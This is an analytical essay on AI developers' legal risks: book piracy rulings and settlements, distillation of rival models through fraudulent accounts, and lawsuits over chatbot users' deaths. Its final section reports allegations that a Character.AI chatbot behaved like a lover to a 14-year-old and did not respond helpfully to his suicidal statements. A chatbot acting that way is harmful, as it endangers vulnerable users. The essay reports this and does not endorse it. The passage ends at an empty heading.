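A language model learns by predicting words in enormous amounts of text, and books are unusually good text for this. Most are well written and keep one style and structure over hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long passages. Judge Vince Chhabria gave these reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), his ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*. One Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of". Anthropic concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, according to Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

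A developer could download books free from a shadow library, a website that offers copyrighted works without permission. It could also buy printed copies and scan them, or pay the copyright owners for a licence.

In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

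In February 2024 Anthropic changed how it acquired books and hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences, but let those conversations lapse and went to distributors and retailers instead. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

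Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Some publishers never replied, and only one proposed a price. Publishers mostly did not own the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors did, and no organisation could sell licences on behalf of them all. Meta had downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether its books were worth having. In spring 2023, after staff escalated the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on them. It confirmed that LibGen held most of the books certain publishers could have licensed to it, and gave up on licensing.

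### What staff wrote about the risk and about rivals

Employees at both companies saw the legal problem. Those at Anthropic became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but the company kept the files. Judge Alsup took these facts from the authors' evidence, and the case settled before a jury could test them.

Entrepreneur Media, a publisher suing Meta, has submitted an internal Meta log to the court. According to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026), one entry records a decision to download files directly instead of by torrent, because torrenting would share the content with outsiders and that would not be legally acceptable. Torrent software downloads a large file in pieces from many other users and normally uploads pieces to them in return. Meta does not dispute that it torrented LibGen and another collection,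 Anna's Archive.

Other Meta messages show competitive pressure to use pirated books. One employee wrote that "LibGen is essential to meet SOTA numbers", meaning state-of-the-art test scores, and staff believed that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were using the same sources, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. They were at least partly right about OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, has admitted in other lawsuits that it used books from shadow libraries, Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

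The most revealing OpenAI messages so far concern newspapers. In a filing unsealed in September 2026, news publishers said that employees had told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack" to get around the *New York Times* paywall, and that he replied "ah nice". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence* reports the exchange. The publishers chose which lines to quote, and no court has yet decided what the messages prove.

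### Two rulings in one week

Two judges of the same court issued the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings two days apart in June 2025. Both rulings depended on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Alsup held that training was fair use, because a model that writes new text serves a very different purpose from the books it learned from, and nobody alleged that Claude gave users copies of the plaintiffs' books. He held that scanning purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one and stayed within the company. But he ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had wanted "all the books in the world" and meant to keep them forever, including books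 it had decided not to train on.

Alsup noted that another large technology company had soon reached a licensing agreement with a major publisher, and that Anthropic itself later bought the books it had pirated. The rival's licence and Anthropic's purchases counted against Anthropic because they helped to show that it could have acted lawfully from the beginning. Alsup wrote that buying the books later would not excuse the earlier downloads, though it might reduce the damages.

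Chhabria ruled for Meta and openly disagreed with Alsup about the downloads. He thought a court should judge a download by its purpose. Meta downloaded the books to train its Llama models, and since he found the training highly transformative, he found the downloading transformative too. The rulings differ partly because the authors suing Meta could not show that it had kept a general-purpose library, but the judges also read the law differently. Alsup doubted that downloading a pirated copy of a book on sale in shops could ever be fair, even if the developer trained on it at once and then deleted it.

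Chhabria took a much harsher view than Alsup of AI's effect on the market for books. Alsup had compared AI-written competition to the books that schoolchildren might write after learning from good authors. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because one person with a model can easily produce countless competing books. He expected training without permission to be illegal in most cases because it floods the market, a theory called market dilution. Meta won only because the thirteen authors suing it had offered no evidence of dilution, and the ruling binds only those thirteen. Anthropic still faced a trial that could have ruined it, even though Alsup had approved of training.

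The two judges did agree that authors cannot count lost fees for training licences as harm. Chhabria reasoned that any copyright owner could otherwise defeat fair use by saying it would have charged for the disputed use.

### What the piracy cost Anthropic

Alsup listed six pirated titles by the three authors who sued Anthropic. Copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so those six books could have cost the company at most $900,000. In the summer of 2025, Alsup let the three authors represent everyone in the same position, a class that eventually covered 482,460 books.

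| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one copy, at an assumed price | $20 | $9.6 million |
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that would require well over a million qualifying books. Even the $72 billion figure gave Anthropic reason to settle, since a one-in-fifty chance of that maximum award carried about the same expected liability as the settlement. Wolters Kluwer calls this "bet-the-company" litigation. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class, but it settled in August 2025, before that court ruled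 and a few months before the trial.

Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion settlement but not the worst case, a $72 billion award. Its revenue was growing quickly. Alsup's ruling put it at over $1 billion a year, and by early September 2025 the company was reporting an annual rate of more than $5 billion. It announced a $13 billion funding round at the same time, which valued it at $183 billion. The settlement equaled up to 30% of a year's revenue, 12% of the funding round and less than 1% of the company's value. A $72 billion award would have been more than five times the funding round.

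Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed books by April, and only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, had arrived in time. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this leaves roughly $3,127 for each claimed book. Authors still under contract usually share that amount equally with their publishers.

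Payment may take some time. Anthropic is paying in instalments that run to September 2027. In August, two groups of lawyers appealed over fees, and a class member whose objections the judge had rejected appealed against the settlement itself.

The settlement ends only claims over past copying of the listed books. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the company told the court that it had not used those collections to train any model it released commercially.

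### Did legal exposure deter piracy?

The risk of a lawsuit seems to have changed how Anthropic got new books without persuading it to delete the pirated ones it already had. Anthropic hired Turvey in February 2024, when other developers were already facing copyright suits and six months before the authors sued Anthropic. Its staff also gave legal reasons for their doubts about pirated books.

Being sued did not stop Meta from downloading pirated books. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* sued in 2023, and in early 2024 the company downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries. Meta says its lawyers reviewed the download internally.

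The settlement came three to four years after Anthropic's main downloads, too late to affect them. Buying seven million books at $20 each would have cost $140 million, not counting scanning. Even if a developer in 2021 had known it would owe $1.5 billion if it lost, downloading the books would still have been cheaper on average as long as it put its chance of having to pay below about 9%. The real threshold was probably a little lower, since some of the seven million were duplicates and second-hand books cost less than $20.

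That calculation leaves out time, which mattered more. By September 2025, the $1.5 billion settlement equaled 0.8% of Anthropic's value. If having the books early had added even 1% to that value, Anthropic would have gained more from the piracy than it paid to settle. Nobody has shown that it did. But for a company growing this fast, damages that arrive years later look like a weak deterrent, because the company can pay them with money it raised in the meantime.

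The settlement also covered far fewer books than were pirated. To be on the list, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, and owners of unregistered books got nothing. Spread over all seven million downloaded copies, the $1.5 billion comes to about $214 each. That is still around ten times the price of a new book, so anyone who expected to be sued and had time to buy the books would have spent less by buying them.

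Later developers face a greater risk. Lawyers now know that a suit over shadow libraries can produce a very large settlement even where training is fair use, and a developer that pirated books after *Bartz* would struggle to deny acting wilfully. But the settlement sets no precedent, and because Anthropic settled, no appeals court has decided whether Alsup or Chhabria was right about downloads.

### The cases against Meta and six developers

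*Kadrey v. Meta* continues, now mainly over uploading. The authors say Meta gave pieces of their books to other users by torrenting. In March 2026 Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta had contributed to those users' infringement. Meta has argued that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because uploading is part of how BitTorrent, the system it used, works.

Three other plaintiffs suing Meta tried to disprove this by demanding records from OpenAI and Anthropic showing how each had set up its torrent software. If a rival had switched off uploading, Meta could have done so too. Both companies refused, and in September 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with them, reasoning that the plaintiffs' own expert could test what the software allows.

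Hixson has been less accommodating to Meta. In October he ordered the company to name everyone who decided to download the shadow libraries or to torrent them, including people who took part in group decisions, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta had said that no one formally approved the torrenting and that engineers had decided on it among themselves. The company must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that were deleted in July 2023. Zuckerberg has to testify in four of the copyright cases, according to Moreno's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* (2026). Whatever damages follow, the litigation is already forcing Meta to disclose internal information and taking up some of its chief executive's time.

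Some authors who left the Anthropic settlement are seeking more than $3,000 a book. If all 1,802 opted-out works were awarded the maximum statutory damages, the total would be $270 million; at the minimum, it would be $1.4 million. On 22 December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers filed a single suit against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the search company Perplexity, accusing them of a "deliberate act of theft". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025), this was the first copyright suit over xAI's training. xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies", and Perplexity said it does not index books.

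The writers' *Amended Complaint* (2026) added Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia in March. The court has since sent the claims against OpenAI to New York, according to AI Law Wiki's *Carreyrou v Anthropic PBC*, and Carreyrou's company, Cambronne, has a separate suit against Meta before Chhabria. None of these claims has reached a judgment. Because they cover so many developers, they could spread the cost of piracy more evenly than the Anthropic settlement did, though each company will be judged on its own downloads.

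### The OpenAI cases

Judge Sidney Stein in New York is hearing the suits against OpenAI and its backer Microsoft. The plaintiffs include book authors, the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other news publishers. The parties have argued over whether Stein can decide fair use without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that publishers asserting 10.8 million works were waiting for his ruling. If all those works qualified for statutory damages, the minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum $1.6 trillion, more than any company could pay.

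The publishers have the kind of evidence the *Kadrey* authors lacked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work and would become more so. Microsoft's own figures showed that people clicked through to the *Times* and the *Daily News* 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. These click-through figures are strongest against chatbots that look up articles and summarise them. They are less direct evidence about training, and Stein could treat the two practices separately. The publishers attack both in their brief of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

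Licensing could also count against OpenAI. David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers that license to AI companies, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers, and that these prove news has a market price. If Stein agreed, each licence one developer bought would make it harder for another to defend taking similar material for free. The two California judges rejected this kind of argument, but their rulings do not bind Stein. The appeals court above him did count lost licence fees in a leading decision, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994).

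Matthew Sag, a law professor supporting OpenAI, argues in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet. He also treats OpenAI's use of "unsavory sources" as a question of market harm rather than a separate use needing its own defence, which is closer to Chhabria's approach to downloads than to Alsup's.

The US government supports OpenAI as well. In September it told Stein that it had a strong interest in his rejecting the claim that training on copyrighted text is illegal, citing scientific progress and national security among its reasons. The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* reports that an official said the administration would never let copyright law put the country behind its foreign adversaries. The worry is that a limit on American developers would not bind their foreign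 competitors. Chhabria had already addressed a version of this argument in *Kadrey*, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing copyright cases would stop the technology, because companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to pay for what they needed. He noted that a developer whose fair use defence fails usually has to buy a licence.

### What a more careful developer would have lost

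A developer that bought books in 2021 instead of pirating them would have had to pay $140 million for seven million books, a very heavy expense for a company in its first year, as Anthropic was then. It would also have lost time, perhaps a year or so, given that Turvey's team started work in early 2024 and Anthropic had millions of scanned books by June 2025. Waiting for licences could have taken much longer, and Meta's experience suggests that in 2023 a developer might not have got enough of them at any price.

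It is uncertain how much worse Anthropic's models would have been without the pirated books. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained without the authors' books, or any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. If the company is right that it kept LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror out of its commercial models, those libraries helped it mainly with research, such as testing which mixtures of books worked best. Anthropic's statement does not cover Books3. Meta trained Llama on LibGen after its staff had called the collection essential, so abstaining would probably have hurt Meta more.

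Alsup's ruling gives newcomers a fairly cheap legal way to obtain books for training. They can buy second-hand copies, scan them and train on them without asking anyone. This also limits what publishers can charge for licenses, since few developers would pay thousands of dollars to license a book they could buy for $20. Large companies can still bear the cost more easily, but even $140 million is about 1% of what Anthropic raised in a single round in 2025. Books alone are therefore unlikely to keep a well-funded newcomer out, provided other courts follow Alsup on training.

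News is different, because a developer cannot buy a newspaper's whole digital archive second-hand. If Stein rules that training on articles requires permission, every American developer will have to license them or do without. Large fixed fees would favour rich firms, as compliance costs do, because they would take a larger share of a small developer's income. Several rich firms already have deals. Meta, for example, has a licence to train on material from Fox Corporation, at a price that the court has kept secret.

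Later entrants cannot safely use pirated books as the leaders did in 2021 and 2022, yet the leaders keep much of what they gained. Anthropic has to destroy its pirated files, but the settlement does not make it retrain its models or give up the customers it won in the meantime. A very small newcomer with too little money to pay a judgment might still take the risk, because class-action lawyers, who pay the costs of a case in the hope of a share of the award, have little reason to sue it. It would face a serious claim only if it succeeded, and by then it might be able to afford a settlement.

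## Training on a rival's model outputs

Developers also train on the answers of competitors' models, a method called distillation. A stronger "teacher" model works through a large set of questions or tasks, and a weaker "student" model learns to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but since early 2025 the leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models against their wishes.

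### What a follower gains

Teaching a model to write software or finish long tasks takes expensive experiments, many of which fail. Once one developer has paid for them, a competitor can train on the resulting model's answers as examples of good work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that a competitor can acquire powerful abilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them itself.

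The amount of training data can be small. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

But the student model does not learn everything the teacher can do, and its developer still needs a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. The Chinese developer MiniMax allegedly followed Anthropic closely in early 2026, redirecting nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

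Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible because a developer collecting answers about programming doesn't need to copy the teacher's refusals to help with weapons.

### The accusations and the replies

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 and surprised the industry with how well such a cheap model could reason. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation that year, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), and Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after the release. In a memo to a House committee in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American developers' work. DeepSeek had said in material published with its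 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data may have contained some of those models' answers.

Peter Wildeford recounts in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic and Google published their own evidence the same month. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, between its Claude models and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

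*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told senators about 28.8 million more exchanges, which it linked to Alibaba. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, and its figure for Alibaba had risen fivefold. The table uses the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It also shows daily averages because the counts cover such different periods. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity throughout the three months.

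| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals overstate how many new examples the companies collected. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is true, Moonshot may have more to fear from its customers than from Anthropic, since customers could complain that it deceived them and sent their private data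 to a third party.

OpenAI's September accusation involves much smaller numbers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users in July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but it was not sure that a single group was responsible and did not say how many attempts worked.

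Outsiders cannot easily check any of these figures because the developers making the accusations hold the logs. Three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a September advisory and said DeepSeek's activity had begun by late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' records.

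Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A former head of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

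### Which laws might apply

Distillation is not in itself illegal, so a developer's claim has to rest on how its rival obtained the outputs or what the rival had promised. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaches a contract. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Contract law also sets no fixed damages per violation, so the developer would have to prove what it lost.

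A defendant could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. Judge Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's pirated books, accepted this kind of argument in 2024 when he dismissed the social network X's suit against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts. It is unclear whether other judges would apply it to a chatbot's answers.

Copyright offers little protection. American law requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a machine has no copyright.

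Trade-secret law prohibits obtaining a company's valuable confidential information by improper means, such as deception. It is hard to call a model's answers secret when any paying customer can get them. The model's hidden reasoning, which it produces before answering, is a better candidate, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it "protected reasoning". Developers can also point to *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes in bulk could be trade-secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

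The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read it narrowly, holding that people who may use a system do not break the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. That reading would help a paying customer who merely ignored the terms, but much less so if a company had used stolen credentials, as Anthropic alleges.

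No American developer appears to have sued any of the companies it accuses, so no court has tested these theories on distillation between AI rivals. A suit would also be risky for the accuser. The defendant could demand records about the accuser's own training data, and if the accuser lost, all the other developers trailing the leaders would conclude that the practice is legally safe.

### The charge of hypocrisy

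Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for seeking protection they did not give to authors. The criticism is fair, since both companies used pirated books.

In some ways the authors had a stronger legal claim than Anthropic. They owned registered copyrights that carried statutory damages, whereas Anthropic would have to rely mainly on its terms of service and the alleged fraud. But American courts approved training on books partly because a language model serves a different purpose from a book. A distilled model serves the same purpose as its teacher and competes for the same customers, so a distiller that needed this defence would find it harder to use.

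Fraud is unlawful even if the charge of hypocrisy is fair. But the charge makes new legislation awkward for the developers, because if Congress required permission to train on a chatbot's answers, authors could reasonably ask why their books didn't get the same protection.

### Companies that American courts cannot easily reach

An American court can order an American developer to pay damages or withdraw a model, and can seize its assets if it refuses. DeepSeek has few assets in the United States, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. A court order also cannot recall an open-weight model once people around the world have downloaded its published weights. This resembles the two-firm example in which training on a rival's outputs is profitable for only one firm because its expected liability is lower.

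Some Chinese developers are easier to reach through legal action than others. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, has a large business abroad. In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not on any of Anthropic's lists. Its foreign business may have made it more cautious, but the ban came years before Washington threatened sanctions, so legal exposure is only one possible explanation.

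Banning accounts has not stopped the practice. Just Security reports that new accounts appeared within hours to replace those Anthropic had banned. The American government can also apply pressure, but by mid-October it had used few of its powers specifically against distillation. The White House issued a memo in April, and both houses of Congress have been considering bills. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had listed no company over distillation as of October.

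Diplomacy makes the threat of blacklisting less credible. The US government nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*.

The US government has acted more forcefully on computing power. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the limit, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The government does not have to prove copying to apply the rule, but Chinese companies also gain nothing under it by refraining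 from copying, since it covers ByteDance and Moonshot alike.

China's government may also restrict what its developers release. In October it proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports and began requiring companies to register some transfers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that openness has won Chinese developers trust and users worldwide but has cost them revenue. It is not yet clear what would count as exporting a model.

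### Whether the disadvantage lasts

Moonshot's own assessment suggests that copying has not closed the gap. In July the company said that Kimi K3, its open-weight model, still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models it had tested, according to CyberScoop. These tests were not independent, but Moonshot had little reason to exaggerate its rivals' lead.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

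Recent delays suggest that distillation matters. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new chip rule could push the release into 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Nobody has quantified the delay from the safeguards alone. Z.ai has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If so, better engineering can make up for part of what Z.ai can no longer copy.

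Leading developers lose little by not distilling their rivals' models, since they have less to learn from weaker models, but they lose lead time when rivals distill theirs. For example, a new ability might cost a developer $1 billion to create and earn it an extra $200 million a month until a rival matches it. A 12-month lead would bring in $2.4 billion, but if distillation cut the lead to four months, it would bring in $800 million, less than the ability cost. The developer might then invest less, or hurry to the next advance before followers caught up with this one. Legal exposure is more likely to create a lasting disadvantage for an American company in second or third place, which would gain from copying the leader but has assets that a court could seize.

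Developers can also protect a model by not selling access to it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos 5 model, which the public cannot use. But if developers kept their best models private, they would know less about one another's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

Stronger safeguards at one company can also lead followers to copy another company's models instead. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy (Constantin, 2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate against distillation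 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Followers will still have a way to catch up if even one developer leaves a strong model easier to copy.

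## Chatbots and users' deaths: Character.AI, Google and OpenAI

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. In January 2020 the company announced Meena, a language model trained on conversations, and said it would not yet release a demonstration because of problems with safety and bias. Two of Meena's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to let people use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness.

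Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, celebrities and figures from fiction. It opened to the public in September 2022. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that large companies faced too much brand risk to launch anything fun. Garcia (2025), the mother of a boy who died after using the app, cited Shazeer's 2023 interviews in her testimony to the US Senate.

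### Why Google waited, and why it stopped waiting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later Google's staff asked their leaders whether the company had missed its chance, and CNBC reported the answers. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said Google faced far more reputational risk than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. People expect correct answers from Google, but language models can give false ones. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the company had to be bold and responsible.

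Dean and Pichai both had an interest in presenting the delay as prudence. Three years later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had underinvested in the technology and had been too scared to show it to people because chatbots say dumb things. Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves fewer opportunities to show search ads. All three men described a fear of embarrassment, and none mentioned being sued.

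Google announced its chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The reputational risk was real, but Google still opened Bard to the public the next month. In the earlier two-firm example, a practice brings the same gain whatever the rival does. Google, however, seems to have had much more to lose by not releasing a chatbot once ChatGPT showed how many people wanted one.

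In August 2024 Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and many of their researchers and bought a licence to Character.AI's technology. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) reports a licence fee of $2 billion, part of which helped buy out early investors. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* puts the whole deal at $2.7 billion. The companies had considered an ordinary takeover but concluded that regulators would probably block it.

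That fear of antitrust law affected who would bear the later lawsuits. Google got the people and the technology, while Character.AI remained a separate company and kept the app, its users and any claims they might bring. Character.AI's employees took over ownership, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company stopped building its own models and ran the app on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, so it no longer competed at the frontier.

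### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character and felt he had fallen in love with it, according to the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports the allegation that the company did not tell his parents or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

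In October 2024, two months after the Google deal, Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), both founders, Google and Alphabet. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly from her son's use of the app). The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes.

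Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to treat them as speech at that stage (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). But she found that Character Technologies could rely in its defence on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

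Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself. For example, a claim that it failed to check users' ages could go ahead as a product claim, but a claim about the ideas a character expressed could not. The distinction may be hard to apply, because Garcia's central complaint was about a chatbot that behaved like a lover, which could be either a design choice or the content of a conversation.

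The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and, according to the law firm Wisner Baum, the claims against Alphabet. Google remained a defendant, even though it had never run the app. Garcia alleged that Google had helped develop the technology and knew it was dangerous, citing its own researchers' earlier warnings about such models as part of the evidence.

In ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would give her a legal claim. Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of the decision, predicted in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it would encourage more suits whether or not plaintiffs eventually won, and more suits followed.

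In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The settlement spared both companies a trial and left the main legal questions unresolved by an appeals court. AEI, a think tank, lists these as whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether it can be said to have caused a suicide that had many influences, and whether the First Amendment protects its output.

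In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Conway's decision does not bind other trial judges, so OpenAI may persuade the judge in this case.

### Raine v. OpenAI

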